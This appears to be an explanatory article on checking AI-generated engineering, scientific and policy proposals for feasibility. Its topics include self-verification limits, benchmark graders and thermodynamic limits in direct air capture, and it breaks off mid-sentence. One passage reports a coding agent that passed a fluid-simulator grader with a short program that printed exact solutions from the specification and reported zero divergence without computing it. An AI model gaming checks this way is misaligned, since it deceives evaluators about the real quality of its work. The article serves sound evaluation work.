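# Checking whether AI-generated scientific, engineering and economic proposals are feasible

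## What a feasibility check is and what it can decide

A feasibility check tests a proposal before anyone builds, tries or enacts it. The checker compares the proposal with physical laws and resource limits, computes what would happen if it were carried out, and looks for ways it could fail. Engineers, chemists and budget offices have long checked each other's ideas this way. They now also have to check proposals from AI systems, chiefly large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text and write new text on request.

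Here, a proposal is a design, an experiment plan, a candidate material or a policy, together with the claims made about it. The AI system that produces it is the *generator*. In science, a generator might propose a crystal that no one has made and claim that it is stable and conducts lithium ions well enough for a battery. In economics, it might propose a charge for driving into a city centre and claim that traffic will fall by a fifth and that the revenue will pay for extra buses. In engineering, Guo, Li and colleagues gave language models 101 design tasks from nine fields for their paper *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025). They illustrate this kind of work with a controller that keeps the temperature of a stirred tank steady. Infinitely many controllers would meet the same requirements, so there is no single correct design to compare an answer with. They therefore used a program to test each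 design against fixed requirements, often by simulation. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o3, passed about 34% of the time.

### Why checking has become the bottleneck

Writing a proposal takes far less time and equipment than gathering evidence about it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers. One of them, Eurekaverse, writes training environments for robots. A full run costs about 15 US dollars in language-model fees, but it also occupies eight graphics processors for about 24 hours, because testing an environment means training a robot in it. Those figures cover only tests in simulation. For a new drug, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives days to weeks for synthesis, weeks to months for toxicity tests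 and years for clinical trials. Running experiments in parallel helps only partly, since many of them depend on the results of earlier ones. *Scaling Science* (2026) adds that samples and instruments are also limited. These constraints vary by field, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical disciplines will speed up first.

Judging proposals just by reading them has limits, whether experts or language models do it. *SFBench* (2026), a set of test claims about materials from a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, notes that expert assessment is slow and does not scale. Language models are fast but only modestly accurate at forecasting. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025) gave models 8,400 claims from materials science papers and let them use only information from before each paper appeared. The best model reached 72% accuracy.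 Models exceeded 93% on ordinary fact-checking of the same kind of claim, so the difficulty was in predicting the result rather than understanding the claim. These were models of early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Plausible ideas also tend to look worse once people carry them out, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an experiment in which this drop was larger for AI-generated research ideas than for human ones.

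### Three questions that people confuse

A feasibility check addresses whether a proposal can be carried out and whether it would have the effects claimed for it. It does not address whether the proposal is worth doing. For example, a city can certainly charge drivers, but a check would also have to establish whether traffic would then fall by a fifth, as claimed. Whether that reduction would justify the burden on people who have to drive depends on values and on what else the city could do with its effort, so it is outside the check.

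Research papers define "feasibility" in more than one way, so a feasibility score can easily measure something other than what the reader has in mind. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (2026) counts a claim as feasible if it fits established knowledge and some concrete experiment could support or refute it. The rating instructions in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) separate how believable a hypothesis is from how new it is, and use "feasibility" only for whether it can be measured and tested, so a false hypothesis can get full marks for feasibility. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, finds a similar problem with novelty, where a panel's opinion that an idea is new and interesting is often used in place of evidence that it is new and true.

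### The parts of a check

To introduce the vocabulary, suppose the owner of a water tank wants to heat 1,000 litres of water from 20 °C to 80 °C and then keep it within one degree of that temperature.

A *constraint* is a condition that the proposal must meet whatever its merits: conservation of energy, the melting point of the tank lining, the budget. A *simulator* is a program that computes what a system would do from a model of how it works. For the tank the model can be a single equation,

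τ · dT/dt = T_end − T,

where T is the water temperature, T_end is the temperature at which the tank would settle for a given heater setting, and τ is a time that describes how sluggish the tank is. Other simulators take hours or days for one run. In such cases people often train a *surrogate model*, a fast learned approximation of the slow simulator, and its errors then come on top of the simulator's own.

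Engineers keep two kinds of trust in a simulator apart. *Verification* shows that the program solves its own equations correctly. The tank equation has an exact solution, in which the water covers 63.2% of the distance to T_end in time τ. A simple program that advances in ten equal steps over that time gets 65.1%, and with a hundred steps it gets 63.4%, so the error is shrinking as it should. *Validation* compares the answer with measurements, here with a thermometer in a real tank, to show that the equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. A program can pass the first test and fail the second, for instance because the real tank has a cold layer at the bottom. The range of conditions in which simulator and measurements have agreed is the *domain of validity*: say, water between 20 °C and 80 °C with the stirrer running. (Research on language models uses "verifier" for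 anything that judges an answer, which is a much looser sense.)

A check can make two kinds of error: accepting a proposal that fails in practice (a *false pass*) or rejecting one that would have worked (a *false rejection*). Reducing one often increases the other. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compared generic checks of AI output with tests a language model wrote for each task. The generic checks rarely rejected good work but accepted much bad work, while the task-specific tests accepted less bad work but sometimes rejected good work.

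How much a false-pass rate matters depends on what share of the proposals would work. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 proposals would work, and a check passes 10% of the bad ones and rejects 20% of the good ones. It passes 95 bad proposals and 40 good ones, so about 70% of the proposals it passes will fail, even though it classifies almost 90% of the 1,000 correctly.

A feasibility check also adds no new proposals. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) tested progressively stricter checks in two domains. The stricter checks removed deliberately spoiled candidates but did not improve the discoveries from the language model's own proposals, because a filter cannot select a candidate that nobody proposed.

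### Three verdicts, and why they are unequal

Suppose the generator's design for the tank has a 10-kilowatt heater and the claim is that the water reaches 80 °C in one hour. Heating 1,000 kilograms of water by 60 degrees takes 1,000 × 4.19 × 60 ≈ 251,000 kilojoules, or about 70 kilowatt-hours. The heater delivers only 10 kilowatt-hours in an hour, so the proposal is *refuted*, and no improvement to the controller can make it work.

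A 100-kilowatt heater provides enough energy, and a simulator run may show that the temperature reaches its target on time and stays within a degree of it. The verdict is then *not refuted under stated assumptions*, and those assumptions are part of the verdict: the liquid is water, the stirrer mixes it fully, the heat loss is as measured, and the sensor responds without delay.

The owner might instead fill the tank with a resin that thickens and gives off heat as it warms. The simulator will still return a smooth curve, but its equation has no term for either effect, so the curve is no evidence for or against the design. The right verdict is *outside what the check can judge*. A procedure that offers only "pass" and "fail" will give the proposal one of those verdicts anyway. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, sorts whole fields in a similar way. A proof assistant, which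 checks formal mathematics mechanically, gives no false passes relative to the formal statement. Simulations and laboratory tests of candidate molecules err at some rate. Testing some hypotheses at the frontier may take years or require instruments that do not exist.

"Refuted" is a stronger verdict than "not refuted". Every working tank conserves energy, so a design that breaks conservation cannot work, but one that conserves energy can still crack, leak or overshoot. The philosopher Karl Popper made the general point that tests can show a hypothesis false but cannot prove it true. A refutation is valid only if the numbers are right and the constraint is sound, meaning that it holds for everything that works. Treating a rule of thumb as a sound constraint produces false rejections. A refutation also applies only to the proposal as stated. Given a little over seven hours, the same 10-kilowatt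 heater would be enough, ignoring heat losses.

Passing a feasibility check proves a proposal feasible only when the model used in the check fully describes the world in question, as in a formal puzzle. Otherwise, it shows only that the proposal works in the model. *Tycho* (2026) describes a system that plays unfamiliar computer games by writing a program that imitates the game and planning inside it. A plan that works in the program may still fail in the game if it relies on moves the system has never observed. Tycho therefore takes one step at a time and continues with the plan only while the screen matches the program's prediction.

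### Why the check should come from outside the generator

A language model may be unable to check whether its own proposal works, even though checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, tested this early. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported that only about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, then the best model, ran without error and reached their goal. They argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, and proposed that the model suggest a plan, outside critics test it, and the model try again using their objections. In their method, critics that judge correctness must be sound programs, which may be simulators, and a language model may judge only style. With a standard plan checker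 as critic, success in Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks by legal moves, rose to 82% within 15 rounds. Kambhampati and colleagues compared the critics to the reviewers of a NASA mission plan, who can at best certify that they have no objection from their own point of view.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) compared GPT-4's performance when it judged its own answers with its performance when a sound program judged them. When judging its own answers on graph colouring, where linked points must get different colours, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. The content of the criticism it received hardly mattered, since it did about as well when it received none and guessed up to 25 times until the sound program accepted an answer.

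Later work overturned part of this. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues from Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own plans and got results close to those of a perfect checker.

| Study and task | No check | Model checks itself | Sound outside checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stechly and colleagues, graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 34–38% |
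| Stechly and colleagues, Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60–87% |
| Bohnet and colleagues, Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Bohnet and colleagues, Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |

The figures are shares of problems solved, and the ranges reflect how much detail the outside checker sent back. "Cannot" was evidently too strong, but the gain depended on how the model did the checking. Bohnet and colleagues gave it the complete rules of the puzzle and told it to test the conditions of every action in order. On the larger puzzles, this raised accuracy from 56% to about 80%. Without the rules and the step-by-step instructions, the gain was about one percentage point. In effect, the model was doing what an outside checker does, and few real proposals come with a complete set of rules. The remaining errors were mostly false passes, which are the expensive kind because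 someone then spends money on the proposal.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of tasks and found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of another family check them. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that six models answering questions about medical images accepted 71% of wrong answers, and the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the model had made the error itself. Hiding the first answer and asking again did not help much, since 79% of the time the model repeated the mistake or gave an answer compatible with it. These were small open models on a visual task, and the rates may not apply to larger ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested stronger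 models and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in mathematics when the answers were its own. Training can help. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after practice. But training does not guarantee that a model will catch its own errors, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify it.

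An outside checker is of little use if the generator decides what gets checked. *Grading the Graders* (2026) traced every failure it catalogued to the information behind the verdict rather than to the judge. In one failure, a judge that had been right in all 42 of its trial cases received wrongly stated sub-problems from the model it was checking. In another, the model under test had specified the condition to verify. The requirements, input data and constraints must therefore also come from outside the generator.

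### The order of work

The sequence runs roughly from cheap to expensive, so that a proposal with a fatal flaw meets it early.

1. State the claims, with numbers and conditions, and fix in advance what would count as failure. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, build this into a benchmark for research ideas: each proposal must name the observation that would prove it wrong.
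2. Do the arithmetic against physical laws, material limits, supplies and budgets. The 10-kilowatt heater goes no further than this.
3. Simulate what survives, with a simulator whose domain of validity covers the case.
4. Look for what the simulator leaves out, and ask whether the proposal depends on it. A good result from step 3 means little until someone has done this.
5. Analyse how each part, step or assumption could fail, including those that worked in the simulation.
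6. Test physically, or in a limited trial if the proposal is a policy, starting with whatever the earlier steps left most in doubt.

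## Turning a proposal into claims that can be tested

Language models usually describe their designs in prose, and a simulator can't evaluate terms like "strong" or "safe in normal use". The checker therefore starts by rewriting the proposal as claims that a calculation or measurement could contradict. Each claim needs a quantity with a unit, the operating conditions under which it should hold, and the assumptions behind it. It also needs an *acceptance criterion*, which is a measurable condition, fixed before the check, that determines whether the claim passes or fails.

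### A bracket that "holds the load"

Suppose an AI system produces a drawing described as "A lightweight aluminium bracket that bolts to the wall and holds the load of the pump." The drawing specifies the shape, but the checker has to get almost everything else from the pump's owners.

| What the checker asks | What the proposal said | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the load, and which way does it act? | "the load of the pump" | 1,000 newtons straight down at the outer bolt holes; in a separate test, 200 newtons sideways |
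| What holds the bracket? | "bolts to the wall" | Four bolts into a steel frame (assumption: the frame does not bend) |
| Which alloy? | "aluminium" | 6061-T6, a common heat-treated alloy |
| How much stress may the metal carry? | Unsaid | At most 195 MPa anywhere in the part |
| How far may the bracket bend? | Unsaid | At most 1 mm at the outer holes |
| At what temperatures will it work? | Unsaid | −10 °C to 60 °C |
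| How many load cycles must it survive? | Unsaid | 100 million cycles of pump vibration |
| How will the workshop make it? | Unsaid | Milled from one plate, without welds |
| How heavy may it be? | "lightweight" | At most 0.5 kg |

Stress is force per unit of area inside the metal, and one megapascal (MPa) is one newton per square millimetre. The alloy 6061-T6 begins to deform permanently at about 275 MPa. Dividing that by a safety factor of 1.4 gives 196 MPa, which the checker rounds down to 195. The full criterion is that the highest stress in the bracket is at most 195 MPa under a load of 1,000 newtons straight down at the outer holes, at any temperature from −10 °C to 60 °C.

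Suppose a simulator then returns 210 MPa, so the bracket fails. Someone who chose the safety factor after seeing this result could pick 1.3, which raises the limit to about 211 MPa, and the bracket would pass. Either factor may be defensible, so the choice has to come before the result.

Details missing from the proposal can invalidate values that look settled. At around 200 °C this alloy deforms permanently at little more than 100 MPa, so a limit of 195 MPa would be far too high for a part that gets that hot next to an engine. Welding can reduce the strength of the metal beside the seam by half or more. Repeated loading also lowers the limit, and handbooks list about 97 MPa as the stress that the alloy survives for 500 million full reversals. The entry for load cycles therefore needs a second, lower limit on the part of the stress that alternates with the vibration. If nobody can supply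 a missing detail, the checker can assume a cautious value and state it with the verdict, or leave that claim untested. Using a convenient value without disclosing it would make the verdict look better founded than it is.

An AI system can propose answers, but there is little evidence so far that they are reliable. Luo, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *MechFoundry*, point out that software has computed how objects deform for decades, but nothing comparable to a compiler or a test suite checks the choice of supports, loads and materials. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 short descriptions of 50 objects, such as "a park bench". For each object, the agent wrote a brief on how people use it, what supports it and what loads act on it, and then ran the analysis. Two panels of language models graded the sessions, with no human experts. Both panels gave the supports and loads a high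 grade for only 24 of the 50 objects, and the materials for 19. The panels also agreed only weakly with each other (0.19 to 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent was right, and someone who knows the pump should still confirm the table.

*Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) avoids the problem by giving the model the forces, the supports and the available space, and asking it only to design the part. The parts that Claude Opus 4.5 designed had an average safety factor of about 5. Such a part easily meets a strength criterion even if it wastes a lot of metal, so a claim that it is "lightweight" needs a separate numerical limit on weight.

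### EngDesign: requirements written as tests

The benchmark of Guo and colleagues, called EngDesign, consists of requirements that are already in testable form. Its nine fields are operating systems, computer architecture, control, mechanical systems, structures, digital hardware, analogue integrated circuits, robotics and signal processing. Each task has four parts:

1. a description with the goals, specifications and constraints;
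2. a scoring scheme that divides 100 points among separate items, of which the whole benchmark has 473;
3. a program that evaluates the design;
4. a reference design that meets every requirement, which shows that the task is possible.

One robotics task is to specify the gear ratio, wheel diameter, battery capacity and mass of a small robot. The robot must reach 3.0 metres per second, climb a 10-degree slope and cruise for 30 minutes at 2.5 metres per second. Even this description omits how fast the robot must climb.

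The model returns its design in fixed fields, so that the evaluation program can read the values and feed them to a simulator suited to the discipline. The program then reports pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100 and a log. A design passes only if it meets all the requirements. People also found it hard to write good tasks. More than 40 contributors submitted 186 tasks, and reviewers discarded 85 of them because they were unclear, infeasible or not really about design.

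Guo and colleagues last updated their online leaderboard on 18 June 2025. Their paper gives the following results, averaged over three attempts at each task.

| Model | Pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4% | 49.0 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 34.0% | 49.9 |
| o3, high effort | 33.6% | 49.5 |
| o4-mini | 31.6% | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 48.3 |
| o1 | 29.2% | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only tasks) | 25.5% | 44.7 |
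| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.6% | 41.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 20.1% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3 (text-only tasks) | 17.9% | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.7% | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2% | 33.6 |

The scores are higher than the pass rates because a design earns points for each requirement it meets. Partial credit is useful for comparing models, but a bracket that meets eight of nine requirements has still failed. Results also varied by field, with a best pass rate of 69% in robotics and 0% in analogue circuits. Even o1, the most consistent model, passed all three attempts on only 62% of the tasks that it passed at least once, so one good design from a model does not remove the need to check the next. When the models could see the evaluation results and try again, o3 reached almost 60% after ten rounds on a subset of 71 tasks, but still no model tested passed any of the analogue circuit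 tasks.

Guo and colleagues also labelled the failures of three models by hand. Missing domain knowledge and violations of stated constraints together made up roughly 55–67% of the errors. Misapplied textbook patterns and invented content accounted for another 25–30%, and wrong arithmetic for at most 9%. In one processor design, the task explicitly required that loading a value from memory update certain status flags, but o4-mini switched the update off. Written criteria catch this kind of error easily. They help less with missing domain knowledge, because the person writing them may lack the same knowledge.

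On the evidence so far, newer models have improved only slightly on these results. In *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reran 92 of the 101 tasks. Working alone, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 53.2 and GPT-5.2 averaged 51.9. GPT-5.2 reached 65.4 inside a system that monitored the simulation as it ran and corrected the design. These scores should be compared with the best average score of 2025, 49.9, not with the 34% pass rate. The smaller set may also be easier, since it omits nine tasks that need closed-source simulators and no longer lists analogue circuits as a field.

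Later models still struggle with other engineering tasks. In *EngiWorld* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 45.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol 42.6 on computer-aided design, and no model scored above 12.5 on computer-aided manufacturing. *SimuVerity* (2026) had six AI agents build models in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems. The agents delivered a model in 84% of attempts, but the model ran in only 69% and met the basic engineering requirements in 48%, so "the simulation runs without errors" would be a poor acceptance criterion.

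### When the test is wrong

A failed test can also mean that the test is faulty. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, asked coding agents to revive ten scientific programs that no longer ran or had lost essential parts. The agents also had to write thirteen industrial programs from specifications, including a circuit simulator and an accounting system. Hidden programs graded the results. While building and auditing these graders, the researchers found 28 defects in them, of which 24 made the graders reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

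Some of the false rejections occurred because the task prescribed a method that could not meet the required tolerances. In another case, the reference answer for foreign-currency amounts included a scale factor that the specification never defined, and three models produced identical figures that were marked wrong. A third defect went unnoticed because the reference program had generated the reference answers it was checked against, so the two always agreed. It was found only when three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference.

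One of the two false passes came from a rule that gave full marks for passing at least 90% of the cases. With 13 circuit designs, 12 passes were enough (0.9 × 13 = 11.7), and the thirteenth circuit had a proven error. A percentage threshold makes sense for numerical agreement, but a logic circuit is incorrect if it gives even one wrong output.

The more serious false pass concerned a simulator for fluid flow. Such a program normally divides space into a grid and solves the equations of motion on it. One test of its quality is divergence, which measures how much fluid the program creates or destroys at each point and should be zero for a fluid that cannot be compressed. One agent wrote a 134-line program that had no grid, evaluated exact solutions printed in the task's specification, and reported zero divergence without computing it. After Liu and colleagues corrected the name of one output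 field, the program passed every check. They withdrew their earlier claim that these scores proved real skill in solving such equations. The three strongest models had written genuine solvers, but the score did not distinguish those from the short program.

The ratio of 24 to 2 probably understates how common false passes are, because people look into a test when it fails unexpectedly but rarely when it passes.

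EngDesign contains an example of a doubtful rejection. In a control task that Guo and colleagues present as a failure, o4-mini derived the controller

(17.96 s + 17.04) / (3.3166 s)

and then divided top and bottom by 3.3166 to get

(5.414 s + 5.137) / s.

Dividing the numerator and denominator of a fraction by the same number leaves its value unchanged, so the two expressions describe the same controller, apart from rounding. Guo and colleagues are therefore mistaken in counting this step as an error that alters the controller's gain, though the answer may have failed for other reasons.

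For structural design, on the part of the benchmark that needs no licensed software, all ten model configurations with a result scored exactly 30 points and passed nothing. Perhaps every design earns the same easy points there, but when many candidates fail in the same way, the test itself is worth inspecting.

### How to test a test

The checker should recompute every quantity that affects the verdict, because the generator's own figures are not evidence. If the generator reports a peak stress of 150 MPa and a mass of 0.4 kg for the bracket, the checker calculates the mass from the volume in the drawing and the density of the alloy, and runs a separate stress analysis. The proposal therefore has to include the design or plan itself, not only figures about it. One EngDesign task required the length of a collision-free path for a vehicle and the model's estimate of its own error. The model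 o4-mini ignored the obstacles, gave the straight-line distance of 49.96 metres and estimated its error at about 0.05 metres. If the task had also required the path, a short program could have measured it and checked it for collisions.

Before judging any proposal, the checker should also run designs whose outcome is already known. For the pump, a good design would be a bracket that has carried the same load for years. Bad designs are easy to make from it. Halving the thickness of the arm roughly quadruples the bending stress, and a solid steel version should fail the weight criterion. Ideally, each criterion has at least one bad design that no other criterion catches. An empty file and a file that merely states excellent results are also worth submitting.

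A known good design does not reveal every fault, as the reference program that agreed with itself shows. Liu and colleagues therefore added an "achievability probe": they solved each case by the task's prescribed method and measured the remaining error. Its first use exposed four tolerances that the method could not meet. They also recommend working out a small case by hand, and investigating the test whenever independent candidates agree with each other but not with the reference. The reference may still be right, as it was in one case where four candidates agreed on a different area. The program that generated the answer had repaired a shape whose outline crossed itself, but the grading program had not.

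Finally, someone other than the generator should write the criteria, and the generator should not be able to change them. In Frontier-Eng, a set of 47 engineering tasks described by Einsia, the graders stay fixed while the AI agent revises its design. A generator can still help by listing questions that the owner forgot to ask. Independent graders can still contain mistakes. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the agents had no say in the grading, but the graders had 28 defects. The known designs and the hand calculation are meant to catch such mistakes.

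### What a number leaves out

Even a sound test covers only the part of a goal that someone has turned into numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe a controller that has to keep an object floating steadily in a magnetic field. Five criteria define "steadily": the system must settle within 5 seconds, overshoot by less than 20%, have no lasting error, and keep two separate safety margins against instability. A standard tuning recipe failed two of them, because it overshot by 35% and kept one margin at 32 degrees when the task required more than 45. The five criteria together are much better than any single one, but none of them covers sensor failure.

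Replacing "safe" with a stress limit loses even more of the original meaning. A bracket whose stress stays below 195 MPa can still fall off the wall if the bolts pull out, or weaken where damp aluminium touches steel. A technician may also step on it to reach a valve. The owner would count all of these as safety problems, but the stress limit doesn't cover them.

Replacing "affordable" with a number often loses part of its meaning because the number is an average. Suppose a city decides that its charge for driving into the centre is affordable if households pay on average no more than 3% of their income. If 90 households out of 100 pay 1% and the other ten pay 15%, the average is 2.4% and the proposal passes. It would fail if a second criterion required that no household pay more than 5%. But a household that gives up driving because of the charge pays nothing, so a proposal can meet both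 criteria even if someone in that household can no longer get to work. The checker should therefore keep the original word next to the numbers and write down what they leave out, so that readers of the verdict can see which part of "affordable" nobody has tested.

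## Checks by arithmetic: physical laws, limits and resources

A calculation that takes a few minutes can rule out some proposals. Suppose an AI system produces a plan for direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from ordinary air. Fans blow air over a sorbent, a reusable solid that binds carbon dioxide when cool and releases it at 100 °C. The plan's two main claims are that each tonne of pure carbon dioxide takes 200 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity to capture, and that a fleet of such plants could remove a billion tonnes a year within ten years. An earlier draft gave the first figure as 80 kWh.

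### Units and orders of magnitude

Units are the easiest thing to check, because the two sides of an equation must have the same dimensions. Energy is mass × length² ÷ time² and power is mass × length² ÷ time³, so an energy use of "200 kilowatts per tonne" is missing a factor of time. A program can store the exponents of mass, length and time, which are (1, 2, −2) for energy and (1, 2, −3) for power, and compare them one by one. *AI Buckingham* (2026) describes a system that looks for scaling laws in data. Before the search starts, a language model assigns exponents to each quantity, and the system compares them with those in reference records.

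A unit check can show that an equation is wrong, but not that it is right. For example, a tonne of carbon dioxide contains 12/44 of a tonne of carbon, so 400 kWh per tonne of carbon equals 109 kWh per tonne of carbon dioxide. Both figures are energy per mass, so a unit check would not catch someone confusing them. Redoing the arithmetic also misses many errors. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of language models on medical physics, contains 150 planted errors, of which 14 are in units, 34 are in arithmetic, 44 omit a factor and 58 use a wrong formula or quantity. Redoing the arithmetic alone would catch 23% of them. The proportions in real work may differ, since the researchers chose the errors.

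The next step is a rough estimate of size. *A Review on Direct Air Capture of Carbon Dioxide* (Kaur, Al-Bodour and colleagues, 2026) gives the concentration of carbon dioxide in air as about 426 parts per million, so one tonne is spread through about 1.3 million cubic metres of air. *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Taylor, Marston and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American Physical Society, scales this up to a billion tonnes a year. With air entering at 2 metres per second, the plants would need an intake 20 metres high and about 1,000 kilometres long, even if they caught every molecule. A plan to capture that much with 10 kilometres of the same intake would be too small by a factor of a hundred. The inputs are too rough to show whether a plan is off by a factor of two.

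### Conservation of mass and energy

A mass balance compares what goes in with what comes out. If air enters one unit of the plant at 2 metres per second through an intake of 10 square metres, the unit takes in 72,000 cubic metres of air an hour, which at 25 °C contain about 55 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A claimed output of 70 kilograms an hour is therefore impossible. The mass balance allows an output of 40 kilograms an hour, but the unit would have to catch 73% of the carbon dioxide that passes through it, and the mass balance cannot show whether the sorbent works fast enough for that.

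Whether the claim of 200 kWh is feasible depends on the plant's design. If each kilogram of sorbent releases 44 grams of carbon dioxide per cycle, the plant has to warm 22.7 tonnes of sorbent by 75 degrees for every tonne of gas. At 1.5 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, this takes about 710 kWh of heat, not counting the heat needed to release the gas from the sorbent. With an ordinary electric heater and no reuse of heat, the claim is false. It could be true if the plant passes heat from each hot batch to the next cold one, or uses a heat pump. Suppose the plan includes both.

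The second law of thermodynamics sets the minimum work for the separation itself. Conservation of energy sets no minimum, because ideal gases at a given temperature have the same energy whether they are mixed or separate.

### The least work that separation takes

Imagine a membrane that lets only carbon dioxide through. In air at atmospheric pressure p, carbon dioxide behaves like a thin gas at pressure x·p, where x is its share of the molecules, here 0.000425. To deliver it pure at pressure p, a pump behind the membrane has to compress it by a factor of 1/x. If the pump works slowly and without friction at constant temperature T, the work per mole is

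W = RT ln(1/x) = 8.314 × 298 × ln(1/0.000425) ≈ 19,200 joules,

where R is the gas constant and 298 kelvin is 25 °C. A tonne contains about 22,700 moles, so the minimum is about 437 megajoules, or 121 kWh.

No machine can do this separation with less than 121 kWh. If one could, we could let the pure gas expand back into the air through the membrane, recover 121 kWh, and use only part of it to run the machine again. Repeating this cycle would keep turning heat from the surroundings into work, which the second law forbids. The draft's figure of 80 kWh is therefore impossible with any sorbent.

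That verdict depends on the form of energy used and the purity of the product. Electricity counts fully as work, but heat counts only in part. An engine running between 100 °C and surroundings at 25 °C can turn at most 1 − 298/373, or 20%, of its heat into work. Taylor and colleagues estimate that producing a stream with only 5% carbon dioxide needs about 62% of the minimum for pure gas, or 75 kWh. Their formula counts only the carbon dioxide. Including the air left in the stream lowers the minimum to about 60 kWh, so a checker who relied on 75 kWh would wrongly reject a claim of 70 kWh.

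| Claim per tonne of carbon dioxide | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 80 kWh of electricity, pure gas | Minimum 121 kWh | Refuted |
| 80 kWh of electricity, stream with 5% carbon dioxide | Minimum about 60 kWh | Not refuted |
| 400 kWh of heat at 100 °C and no other energy | At most 80 kWh of work | Refuted |
| 200 kWh of electricity, pure gas at atmospheric pressure | 61% of ideal efficiency | Not refuted |
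| 200 kWh of electricity, pure gas compressed for storage | About 95% of ideal efficiency | Not refuted, but barely credible |

The last row uses Taylor and colleagues' minimum of about 190 kWh for capture and compression together. The limit also does not apply to methods that use a material once, such as spreading crushed rock that reacts with carbon dioxide, because geological processes have already supplied the energy. In "moisture-swing" capture, the sorbent releases the gas when it gets wet, so water supplies part of the energy that would otherwise come from heat or electricity. A checker who counts only electricity could wrongly reject such a design.

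### How 200 kilowatt-hours compares with present plants

A plant that used 200 kWh per tonne would run at about 60% of ideal efficiency. Thermal power stations can reach 75% or more of their theoretical limit, but Taylor and colleagues expect this to be harder for capture plants because the gas is so dilute. They estimate that existing and planned plants need three to ten times the minimum energy, or roughly 360 to 1,200 kWh of work per tonne. These figures were not measured at operating plants.

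*Thermodynamic loss analysis of a liquid-sorbent direct air carbon capture plant* (Long-Innes and Struchtrup, 2022) examines a published Carbon Engineering design that burns natural gas and captures about a million tonnes of CO₂ a year. The gas could in principle supply about 2,440 kWh of work per tonne captured, and the design's efficiency, including compression, is 7.8%. The largest loss, about 39% of the total, is mostly chemical energy that escapes as low-temperature heat. The fans alone use about 82 kWh per tonne, slightly more than the draft's allowance for the whole process.

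The choice of sorbent can raise the energy requirement. Taylor and colleagues note that freeing the gas from present sorbents generally takes at least three times the theoretical minimum, or about 360 kWh. With one of those sorbents, the plant can't meet the plan's 200 kWh figure unless it recovers the energy released when the sorbent binds the gas. With a new sorbent that binds the gas more weakly, the claim remains possible, but the plan then needs evidence that the sorbent still picks up carbon dioxide from air.

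### Material limits

Some material limits follow from chemistry. Each unit of calcium oxide in quicklime binds one molecule of carbon dioxide, so 56 kilograms of quicklime can take up at most 44 kilograms of the gas. A claim that a tonne of quicklime captures a tonne of carbon dioxide per cycle is therefore false. This calculation cannot show how much of the lime will react in practice or how many cycles it will survive.

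Other limits are less strict because they only mark the range that has been tested. Suppose a supplier has tested the plan's sorbent up to 110 °C, and a revised plan heats it to 130 °C. The test results do not show that the sorbent fails at 130 °C, so the revision is unsupported rather than refuted. A melting point or measured decomposition temperature below 130 °C would be stronger evidence against it.

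### Power, land, minerals, labour and time

At 200 kWh per tonne, a billion tonnes a year takes 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, or about 23 gigawatts of continuous power. World demand in 2025 was 31,779 TWh, according to figures from the think-tank Ember in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), so the plan would need about 0.6% of that. If the process used three to ten times the thermodynamic minimum energy, the share would be 1.1% to 3.8%.

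Even if a plan needs only a small share of total generation, the power may not be available. Clean generation grew by 887 TWh in 2025, but demand grew by 849 TWh, which left only 38 TWh to replace other sources. A plan that relied entirely on that surplus would fail this check. It would pass if it included its own power stations instead, but the checker would then have to add their cost, land and construction time. The power source also affects how much carbon dioxide the capture plants remove on balance. At 200 kWh per tonne captured, power from the coal plant that Taylor and colleagues use as an example would cause about 220 kilograms of emissions for each tonne.

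The remaining resources need assumptions, which the checker should state with the result:

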